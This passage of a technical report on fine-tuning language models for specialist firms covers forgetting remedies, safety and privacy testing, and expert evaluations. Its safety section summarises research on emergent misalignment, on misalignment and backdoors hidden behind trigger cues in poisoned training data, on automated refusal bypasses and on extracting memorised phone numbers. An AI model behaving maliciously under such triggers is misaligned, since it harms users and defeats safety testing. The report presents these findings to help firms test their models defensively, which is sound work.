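Few firms have the text their starting model was pretrained on, but a language model can generate something similar. Marek and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a model already trained to follow instructions, only the marker that opens a text. Its output included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge.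 A KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of this drop, and so did a KL penalty on another developer's pretraining text.

The choice of loss mattered. When Marek and colleagues replayed the other developer's text with the ordinary next-token loss, the model forgot *more* than it did without replay. They suggest that the model was then learning a second new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only trains it to keep its predictions. This may be one reason CapTrack, whose supervised runs used general data with an ordinary loss, found mixed effects from that data.

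Replay takes extra computation. Marek and colleagues usually made their general batches a quarter of the size of the batches of new data, so the model processed 25% more text, and the frozen copy also made predictions for the extra text. Replay offset some of this computation by letting the small models train at a high learning rate without the usual damage, and so in less time.

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 46 million weights, and only the Verilog experiment used a model with a billion. A model given an empty prompt will probably write little Polish, so the clinic should prompt the starting model to generate Polish text and add that to the mix.

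Mixing even a small amount of general text into the training data, a method called replay, can reduce forgetting considerably. In Han and colleagues' experiments, a 1% share cut forgetting by 27.7% in a Qwen model and 38.4% in OLMo 2 1B.

### Model merging

Model merging happens after training. A program averages each weight of the fine-tuned model with the same weight of the starting model:

merged weight = (1 − m) × starting weight + m × fine-tuned weight

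Merging takes a weighted average of the starting and fine-tuned models' weights, where m is the fine-tuned model's share. If a weight was 0.40 in the starting model and 0.60 after fine-tuning, the merged weight is 0.50 when m is 0.5 and 0.45 when m is 0.25. For a LoRA model, merging multiplies the addition BA by m, giving W + m × BA, where W is the starting weight matrix.

A merged model halfway between the starting model and the fine-tuned model should keep more than half of the new skill. Suppose each loss grows with the square of the distance from its lowest point, which is the starting model for old text and the fine-tuned model for new text. The halfway model then has a quarter of the fine-tuned model's damage to old text and three-quarters of its gain on new text. Real losses are less regular, so a firm has to test several values of m, which takes no further training.

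The evidence on merging is thin and mixed. Merging restored some general ability to a small Gemma model after medical training, but in CapTrack it also reduced the gains on legal tasks. The clearest figures on how much merging reduces new learning come from robotics. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot-arm control model on one task after another. On one set of tasks, the success rate rose from about 57% to 81.2% without any precaution against forgetting, but only to 66.0% with merging. On two other sets, merging lowered the success rate by 16.6 and 3.6 points. Training without precautions had caused almost no forgetting, so there was little for merging to reverse.

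### Why reinforcement fine-tuning moves the model less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, then compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated tests stayed nearly unchanged with GRPO but fell with supervised fine-tuning, most sharply when the new task was maths.

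A smaller experiment helps explain the difference. A simple network was trained to respond to a picture of a handwritten digit by naming any digit that was odd or even to match, so 0, 4 and 8 were all correct answers for a picture of a 4. Supervised training used labels from one arbitrary set of correct answers, so it could force the network to name 8 when it already favoured 4. Reinforcement learning gave credit for any correct answer, so the network could keep its preference. Both versions learned the task, but the supervised network lost more of its earlier ability to recognise pictures of clothes.

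A tenancy lawyer might write "notice must be served" where the model would have written "you need to give notice". Both are right, but supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards the lawyer's phrase, while reinforcement fine-tuning accepts either. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves, for a simple model that outputs a single token, that fitting such style preferences can disturb what the model previously got right, even if every training answer is correct.

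Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the starting model on the *new* task, as measured by KL divergence. This divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. A firm can conveniently measure it without data on old tasks. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning on school maths: safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models.

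If forgetting depends on distance from the original model, supervised fine-tuning should do as well as reinforcement learning when its training answers are close to what the model would have written anyway. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit experiment by finding the set of correct labels closest to the starting network's preferences. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train a model on answers from a reinforcement-trained one, and it matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. A clinic can apply the same idea without running reinforcement learning by having the starting model write several answers to each question, having a lawyer or a program pick out the correct ones, and training on those.

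In a follow-up study, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) examined the attention heads, the small units that make up the attention layers, in the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model. They identified the 297 heads that mattered for answering science questions. After two passes, the supervised model still used 59.0% of them and the reinforcement-trained model 72.5%. The reinforcement-trained model also kept more of its old abilities even though its outputs had moved further from the starting model's, which is the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues' rule predicts.

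Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Rojas Nunez and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, while Shenfeld and colleagues started from the original model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also measured the divergence on old tasks rather than the new one. The rule may still hold in the setting where it was found, but a firm should test old abilities directly instead of relying on the divergence. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning was slower to learn the new task.

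Other studies also found that reinforcement training does little damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* found a negligible loss of instruction-following in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models after further reinforcement learning. In Hu and colleagues' robot experiments, combining reinforcement learning, LoRA and a large pretrained model almost eliminated forgetting, and removing any one of the three made forgetting significantly worse.

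### Combining supervised data with the model's own answers

For firms without a reliable grader, Li and colleagues offer a method that needs only a set of correct answers from the firm's own field. They first train a copy of the starting model on those answers. This copy, the teacher, gives extra weight to the tokens that the starting model finds hard:

weight of a token = (1 − α) + α × (token's loss ÷ average loss in the answer)

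With α at 0.5 and an average loss of 1.0 across the answer, a token with a loss of 3.0 gets a weight of 2.0, and an easy token with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.55. A KL penalty keeps the teacher close to the starting model. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the starting model learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation, training on answers the copy generates.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 1.7B on three tasks: doing calculations from financial reports, answering medical exam questions and identifying the holding of a court case. The general score is an average of three standard tests.

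| Field | Task score before | Supervised | Two-stage method | General score before | Supervised | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Law | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

The two-stage method scored 1.6 to 2.0 points lower than supervised fine-tuning on the specialist measure, but it preserved about 5 points more general ability. It took 1.7 times as many GPU hours. The untouched model's general score varies by 1.5 points between the three rows, although the model and the tests are the same, so small differences in these columns mean little. Li and colleagues tested models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights.

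### Protecting words that the new data never uses

Han and colleagues looked for where in a network forgetting happens. They trained models on 40 million tokens of a new kind of text, usually Korean, while freezing one group of weights at a time. In five of the six models they tested this way, much of the damage to English and code came from the output layer, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Freezing the least active weights in that layer reduced forgetting by 31 to 51% without reducing the new learning.

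The cause is that training lowers the scores of tokens that never appear in the data. At each position in a Korean text, the update raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others in proportion to their probability. An English word such as "simmer" is never the correct token, so training lowers its score slightly at every position.

The simple update rule from the start of this report would leave such tiny pushes tiny. Most training programs use a method called Adam, which also divides each update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. For a weight whose gradient g is steady,

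size of step ≈ learning rate × g ÷ (g + ε)

where ε is a small constant, by default 0.00000001. If g is 0.0000001, the weight still moves by 91% of a full step. Han and colleagues raised ε to 0.0001 for the output layer only, which cuts that step to about 0.1%. Weights with large gradients keep moving.

This small change removed 39.4 to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven of eight models, which ranged from 410 million to 12 billion weights, without reducing new learning on average. The eighth and smallest model collapsed at its normal learning rate, but the change worked at a lower one. Combining it with 1% replay raised the reduction to 79.8% in the Qwen model. The fix has to happen during training, because correcting the output layer afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

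The method is only useful if the new data lacks much of the old vocabulary. With English instruction data, it removed 6 to 15% of the forgetting. A firm can check in advance whether its data qualifies by counting the tokens. Han and colleagues measured the share of positions in general text whose token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% for maths, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and forgetting rose in the same order. English leases would probably have a lower share than Korean text, but Han and colleagues did not test legal data. Results for one model were unstable, and two of its six runs showed little benefit and learned less. Han and colleagues measured forgetting mainly as a rise in next-token loss, so it is unclear how much better the protected models would answer questions.

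### Recasting new material as familiar procedures

Liu and colleagues changed the training examples instead of the training method. For each worked solution, the model writes a short description of the procedure that covers its steps, checks and common mistakes but leaves out details of the subject. A program finds the closest match among the procedures collected so far and adds it to the prompt, and the model then trains on the answer as usual. A legal clinic's procedure might read "find the rule, find the date that starts the period, count the days, check for exceptions", which would suit both notice periods and appeal deadlines. The procedures are used only in training, and the model is tested without them.

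Researchers trained two 3-billion-weight models on algebra, probability, geometry and intermediate algebra, in that order. The table shows the percentage of problems solved across all four topics at the end of training, the average drop from the best score on each earlier topic, and the average score on five general tests.

| Model and training | Four topics | Drop from best | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
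| Qwen, untouched | 26.25 | – | 74.84 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 19.96 | 42.41 | 58.92 |
| Qwen, recast examples | 25.12 | 7.10 | 72.06 |
| Llama, untouched | 8.69 | – | 74.33 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 20.30 | 4.39 | 69.33 |
| Llama, recast examples | 22.83 | 4.09 | 72.33 |

The fall from 42.41 to 7.10 overstates the benefit of recast examples. Even with them, the Qwen model finished slightly below the untouched one, so it would have been better not to train it at all. The figures also imply that supervised fine-tuning had raised the three earlier topics to an average of about 64%, while recast examples never got them above about 36%. Much of the smaller drop therefore comes from the model having learned less. The Llama result is more encouraging, because recast examples gave better scores than supervised fine-tuning on both the topics and the general tests, though by only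 2.5 and 3 points.

In a separate test on web shopping, search and simulated household tasks, recasting scored 3 to 6 points higher than plain reinforcement learning, but neither method caused much forgetting. The approach also suits procedures better than facts, because a model cannot learn that a notice period is 60 days from a description of how to count it.

### Which remedy fits which firm

A customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can usually control only the data and a few settings, but can still use fewer passes over the data, a lower learning rate and training on correct answers written by the starting model. A firm that trains an open model on its own machines can use any of the remedies and combine them. Merging and the change to ε are worth trying early because they add almost no computation.

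The main tests below used language models with 12 billion weights or fewer, and all the evidence for self-generated replay and recasting comes from models with 3 billion or fewer. Nobody has shown that these results hold for a model as large as Bridgewater's, which has 235 billion.

| Remedy | Data needed besides the firm's own | Access needed | Extra computation | Largest language model in the main tests |
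|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate, fewer passes | None | Training settings | More steps at a lower rate | 4 billion |
| LoRA | None | Weights, or a service that offers it | None; about a third less per pass | 7 billion |
| Replay with a KL penalty | General text, which the model can write itself | Weights and training code | About 25% more text, plus the frozen copy's predictions | 1 billion |
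| Model merging | None | Both sets of weights | Almost none, apart from testing | 4 billion |
| Reinforcement fine-tuning | None, but answers need a reliable grader | Weights, or a service that offers it | High, with many answers per question | 3 billion |
| Two-stage method of Li and colleagues | None | Weights and training code | 1.7 times the GPU hours | 4 billion |
| Higher ε for the output layer | None | Optimiser settings | None | 12 billion |
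| Recast examples | None, but answers need worked solutions | Control of the training prompts | The model writes a procedure for each example | 3 billion |

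## Checking for unsafe behaviour and leaked training data

A clinic that has limited forgetting may have a model that answers tenancy questions well and still writes good Polish. But it might also tell a landlord how to frighten a tenant into leaving, which the starting model would have refused to do, or finish a sentence with another client's phone number. Expert questions don't reveal these problems because they don't test for them.

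### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, as it can any other. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) measured the loss with 330 requests of kinds that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. They fine-tuned two models for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 then graded each reply for harm from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The table gives the percentage of replies graded 5.

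| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The cause may be ordinary forgetting, or a conflict between learning to be helpful and learning to refuse. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

Recent work on specialist data has found smaller losses of safety. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three models of 1 to 2.6 billion weights on health, legal and financial data, then gave them 200 harmful requests. Among the models with safety training, compliance rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, with the largest rise, 10.3 points, in Gemma 2 2B after health training. Paramkusham counted every reply without a refusal phrase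 as compliance, while Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful replies, so the results are not directly comparable.

Medical fine-tuning has mixed effects on safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical training. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their general counterparts, but Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3 8B did worse than its starting model on every safety measure. It made biased judgements in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed in the patient's demographic details, against 6 of 40 before training, though that gap alone could be chance. A firm can't tell from its field whether fine-tuning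 will make its own model less safe.

### When bad answers in one subject spread to others

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice, while a version trained on secure code did not. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% rate of misaligned answers came from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

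Training on bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each. Training on any set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle, while training on correct answers did not. When right and wrong answers were mixed, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with 7 billion weights gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before training on wrong advice and more than 40% of the time afterwards.

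Wang and colleagues attribute this to an internal feature that the network learns from pretraining text, which includes many malicious characters. The feature is active on what such characters say, and training on bad advice makes it more active on every subject. When they artificially strengthened the feature in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made them behave better.

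These training sets were far worse than most firms' records. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had also become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned before training. But a high error rate is not unusual in purchased or public data, as Bridgewater's experts found when they reviewed the BIRD examples. The BIRD errors were in database queries rather than harmful advice, so they may not have the same effect.

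Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both of their runs, and each has more than 200 billion weights. Qwen3-235B is also the model Bridgewater fine-tuned for its document filter. Smaller models are not necessarily safer, though, since the model that gave misaligned answers after training on bad advice had only 7 billion weights.

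The misalignment usually appeared late in training. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the new skill. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and preserved 97.7% of the skill.

### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Further training on good data seems to fix the misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%.

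In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that good data can hide misalignment without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for an answer laid out like code. Training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code, instead of mixing them in, left the same weakness.

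A second experiment trained a model on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when asked about being bored on a road trip, but when asked about being bored on a fishing trip, it gave a misaligned answer 8.7% of the time.

If most of the bad letters in a clinic's files came from one former employee who handled evictions, a model fine-tuned on those files might behave badly only when a client asks about eviction. The clinic's safety test should therefore include questions with the same subjects, wording and layout as the training data.

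Spotting the problem in the data before training would take less work. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict whether a dataset would cause failures such as deception or sycophancy. The best model scored 0.653, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A more structured method scored 0.801. In this method, one model samples the dataset and reports its bad patterns, another rates how strongly and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour, and a formula combines the ratings with how often each failure usually occurs. Removing the examples the method flagged from a real training set improved multiple-choice safety scores in most cases, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

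### How much a fine-tuned model can leak

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on emails from Enron. The data included 2,000 emails that contained a phone number, each repeated one to five times. The team then gave each model the text before the number and checked whether it produced the right digits. The table shows the percentage of numbers recovered.

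| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5 | 37.6 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44.8 | 60.8 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

An outsider would rarely have the exact text that precedes a number, though a former client or the other side in a dispute might. The Enron emails are also public, so some of the numbers may already have been in the starting models' training data.

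Leakage from real hospital notes was much lower. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared only in the prompts, not in the answers the models learned to write. Given the text before a name, Llama 3.2 1B produced the correct name once before fine-tuning and once after. Given the name's first letter as well, it was correct 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but in both cases these were only 15 different names. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses at common names, but the increase means that leaving personal data out of the answers does not fully protect it. The loss covers only the answer, but the model uses the prompt to predict it, so names in the prompt can affect the update.

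### Why repeated passes and duplicates raise the risk

As with overfitting, later passes over the training data mainly teach the model details it can't predict from other documents, such as a client's phone number. Duplicates act like extra passes. If the data contains five copies of a letter, three passes train the model on that letter 15 times.

In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked memorisation during fine-tuning on student essays, clinical cases and invented job applications. Memorisation kept rising until training had run for about ten times as many passes as it took to reach the lowest held-out loss. It was also worse with small datasets and high learning rates. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss prevented much of it but not all, because that loss is an average and barely reflects a few rare details.

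This is a problem for firms that choose a version of the model by its test answers. In the Baseten experiments, answers were as good after eight passes through the training data as after two, although the held-out loss had risen. A firm that chooses the eight-pass version will probably have more of its clients' details stored in the weights.

In the hospital notes, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often Szep and colleagues could extract it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. Removing duplicates is still sensible, since the Enron results suggest it could halve the leakage of a number that appears five times.

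### Cleaning the data before training

Removing names, addresses and phone numbers is only a first step, because it leaves other secrets in place. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, planted 100 invented patients among 5,000 artificial medical records. Each patient had a made-up drug name that appeared nowhere else, and the team inserted each record between one and 64 times. They then used a program to replace identifiers with placeholders, but drug names don't count as identifiers, so the program left them in. Models fine-tuned on the redacted records memorised the drug names about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals. A tenancy clinic has the same problem with a phrase such as "the only tenant above the bakery on Mill Street", which can identify someone without naming them.

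Two methods worked even at 64 copies. The first is differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise to each update. It puts a mathematical limit on leakage, but it made the models clearly worse at predicting new records. In the hospital notes, it cut the number of recovered names by more than 60%, but training was unstable.

The second method is to have a strong model rewrite each record and replace rare details with plausible false ones. This protected the secrets better than plain paraphrasing and preserved more ability than differential privacy, though it has no mathematical guarantee. It can also introduce errors. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the rewritten record of a patient with high blood pressure and tooth decay replaces the made-up drug with a real cancer drug. A clinic using this method would have to check that the invented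 dates still led to the right deadlines.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues change the training instead. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half, then train the final model on the other. For each token they calculate

advantage = ln(probability from the final model) − ln(probability from the reference model)

Suppose the final model gives a client's house number a probability of 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.02. The advantage is ln(0.60/0.02), or 3.4, which suggests that the final model has memorised the number. For an ordinary word with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, the advantage is only 0.02. Penalising large advantages brought memorisation close to that of an untrained model with little loss of performance, but the firm has to train two models, and the final one learns from only half the records.

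### Adding safety examples

A firm can mix safety examples, which are harmful requests paired with refusals, into its training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 of them to the Alpaca dataset, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies with the worst grade fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1% respectively. These shares are roughly a third lower, but still about four times the 5.5% before fine-tuning, and using more than 250 examples made little difference.

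Paramkusham got the opposite result. Safety data raised compliance with harmful requests by 9.6 points on average. This may be because he used the answers that people had preferred in an older collection of conversations, and the better of two answers is not always a refusal. His models also trained on about four times as much legal and financial data in these runs as in the ordinary ones. A firm should use actual refusals, perhaps written by the starting model, and check that they helped.

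Firms with access to the weights can also try to repair a model after training. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, copied the internal signal for refusal from the starting model into the fine-tuned one. Before the repair, a medical version of Llama 2 refused every harmful request in a plain test, but software that searched for wordings to get past its refusals succeeded 31% of the time. An early version of the repair cut this to 4%.

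### What to test before release

The clinic should run the same safety questions on the starting model and the fine-tuned one, including:

- harmful requests, some of them from its own field, such as how to force out a tenant illegally
- harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to evict someone lawfully, to catch needless refusals
- open questions unrelated to housing, to catch emergent misalignment
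- some of the same questions in the style of the training data.

People should read a sample of the replies, because automated checks can misjudge them. Paramkusham's program at first looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes and missed those with curly ones, which made one model look several times less safe than it was. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up shifted safety scores by surprising amounts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that conclusions could depend on the choice of benchmark and judge. With 200 harmful requests and a compliance rate of 5%, the margin of error from sampling alone is 3 percentage points, about the size of Paramkusham's average rise. The clinic should therefore train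 and test more than once before it trusts a small difference.

To test for leaks, the clinic can add about 100 invented clients to the training data, each with an invented phone number. After training, it gives the model the text before each number and checks whether the model produces the number. It should do the same with real records and compare the results with those from the model before fine-tuning. Even if none of the 100 invented numbers appears, the true leak rate for similar records could be as high as 3%. Szep and colleagues found that this simple method gives roughly a lower limit on leakage, because more elaborate prompts can extract more.

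Similarly, a model that passes a safety test may still be unsafe. Qi and colleagues showed that someone who controls the training data can hide bad behaviour behind a secret cue. Their model gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without the cue and 63.3% with it. A clinic that buys training data should therefore know who wrote it. If a record must never reach another client, the clinic should leave it out of training and keep it in a retrieval system that checks who is asking.

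## Testing the fine-tuned model on expert questions

A fine-tuned model may pass its safety and privacy tests and still be no better at specialist work than the model it started from. To compare them, a firm gives both models the same expert questions and documents, and writes the best prompt it can for each. It should also group the questions by the skill they test, because a model can get better at recalling facts without getting better at using them.

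### Recalling facts

The clearest gains are in astronomy. In *AstroMLab 3*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B on 3.3 billion tokens, mostly from about 250,000 astronomy preprints. They then used supervised fine-tuning on a mixture that included 8.8 million questions and answers that a model wrote from those papers, and merged the result with Meta's instruction-following version of Llama. They tested the new model, AstroSage, on 4,425 multiple-choice questions based on review articles that they had kept out of the training data. AstroSage scored 80.9%, against 72.9% for Llama. Two astronomers on the team scored about 68%, but they took only about 30 seconds per question and could not look anything up.

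De Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in *AstroMLab 4*. Its score on 3,846 of the questions rose from 82.5% to 89.0%, about the same as much larger general models of late 2025 such as GPT-5.2 (89.4%). Most models did no better when allowed to reason before answering, probably because the questions mainly test recall.

Recall also improved in a study of farming advice for Bihar, India, where the right answer can depend on local planting dates and pesticide approvals. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, collected 11,966 questions from farmers, and agronomists corrected a model's answer to each. The team split the answers into single facts, such as one dose of fertiliser on one date, and fine-tuned GPT-4o Mini on three-quarters of the questions. On 1,197 held-out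 questions, the share of the experts' facts that appeared in the model's answers rose from 26.2% to 50.3%.

The tuned model also wrote about 40% more facts per answer, but the share of its facts that matched the experts' fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. It did best on irrigation, where advice is fairly standard, and worst on when to harvest, which depends on the weather, the crop variety and the market. Singh and colleagues suspect that training partly taught the model to write out facts it had learned before fine-tuning. A prompt asking for complete lists might have achieved some of the same gain. They did not compare the tuned model with retrieval.

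### Specialist vocabulary

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) found a case where medical training did not help a model with medical words. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. In one test, the models read a line from a patient's record and chose the right definition of a term from five options. In the other, they judged whether a word in a record was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. Half of the words were jargon.

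| Test | Questions | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Spotting jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The gap on definitions could be due to chance, but the gap on spotting jargon is too large for that. UltraMedical got 368 questions wrong that Llama got right, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. Llama got 197 wrong that UltraMedical got right, nearly all because it had missed jargon. UltraMedical was also overconfident, meaning its answers were right less often than the probabilities it gave them implied.

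To find the cause, Keng and Sun calculated how much each part of the network contributed directly to the final answer. Largely the same parts mattered in both models, but medical training had strengthened a few parts that favour the answer "jargon". It did not seem to have reorganised what the model knew about jargon. When they adjusted only the weight given to each part, the weights of two of these parts fell almost to zero and UltraMedical's score rose to 56.1%. The same procedure lowered Llama's score by a point, because Llama did not have the same bias to correct.

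This result comes from one pair of small models, and the method misses any effect that one part of a model has through another. Keng and Sun also could not separate the effect of the medical data from the effect of UltraMedical's training procedure. They tried to train a controlled version, but the results were too unreliable to use.

A tenancy model could develop a similar bias. After training on thousands of eviction letters, it might treat "the landlord gave no notice before the plumber came" as a question about ending the lease. The clinic's test should include questions that use legal words in their everyday senses, and record the model's confidence in each wrong answer.

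### Reading real records

In an earlier comparison, most medical models gained little from their medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they were trained from, using exam-style questions about medical knowledge and questions about clinical notes. The study compared each pair first with prompts alone, then after fine-tuning both models on the task. The table shows the percentage of comparisons with each result, counting only statistically significant wins.

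| Questions | Medical model won | No clear difference | Starting model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, prompts alone | 9.0 | 56.2 | 34.8 |
| Clinical notes, prompts alone | 28.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| Medical knowledge, both fine-tuned | 53.8 | 46.2 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, both fine-tuned | 6.7 | 90.7 | 2.7 |

Medical training gave the models a better start for learning exam questions, but by only 1.6 points on average, and the advantage almost disappeared on clinical notes. One likely reason, as with the medical models in *BRIDGE*, is that many had trained mainly on journal articles. Two medical models did better in most of the clinical-note comparisons with prompts alone, but both came from a version of Llama 2 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Their medical training included conversations, so they may have improved just by learning how to answer.

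These models date from 2023 and 2024. Those built on Llama 3 tended to gain less on exam questions than those built on Llama 2, which suggests that medical training adds less as starting models improve. Writing from hospital notes may also be hard to improve. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports little or no gain from fine-tuning small models to write these summaries, though limits on input and output length may have held the models back.

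### Applying a rule to a case

In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning makes models better at using a law they are given. They trained six small models with LoRA on 2,165 examples from Bangladeshi law, most of them pairing a question with the section that answers it. They then asked 150 new multiple-choice questions, both with no law in the prompt and with the right section alongside four others from the same act. An answer counted only if the model chose it in all four orders of the options. The table shows four of the six models, with scores averaged over three training runs.

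| Model | No law, before → after (%) | Law supplied, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.7 → 44.9 | 27.3 → 41.8 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 38.7 → 52.0 | 57.3 → 71.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 70.0 → 58.9 | 84.7 → 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 76.7 → 69.1 | 94.0 → 91.1 |

Fine-tuning helped the weakest models and harmed the strongest, but there was no clear evidence that it taught any of them to use the law. Supplying the law raised Qwen3.5 0.8B's score by 18.6 points before training (57.3 − 38.7) and by 19.8 after (71.8 − 52.0), so almost all of its 14.5-point gain with the law supplied came from something other than reading the statute. Across the six models, the boost from supplying the law changed by −1.8 to +5.1 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

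On real bar exam questions, the three weakest models did benefit more from retrieved law after training, by 5 to 7 points, but the exam's answer key doesn't show whether the search had found the right section. Each training example supplied only one section. Training with several might teach a model to pick out the one that applies, but Mahadi and colleagues lacked the computing power to try it.

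### Long problems, conflicting evidence and missing information

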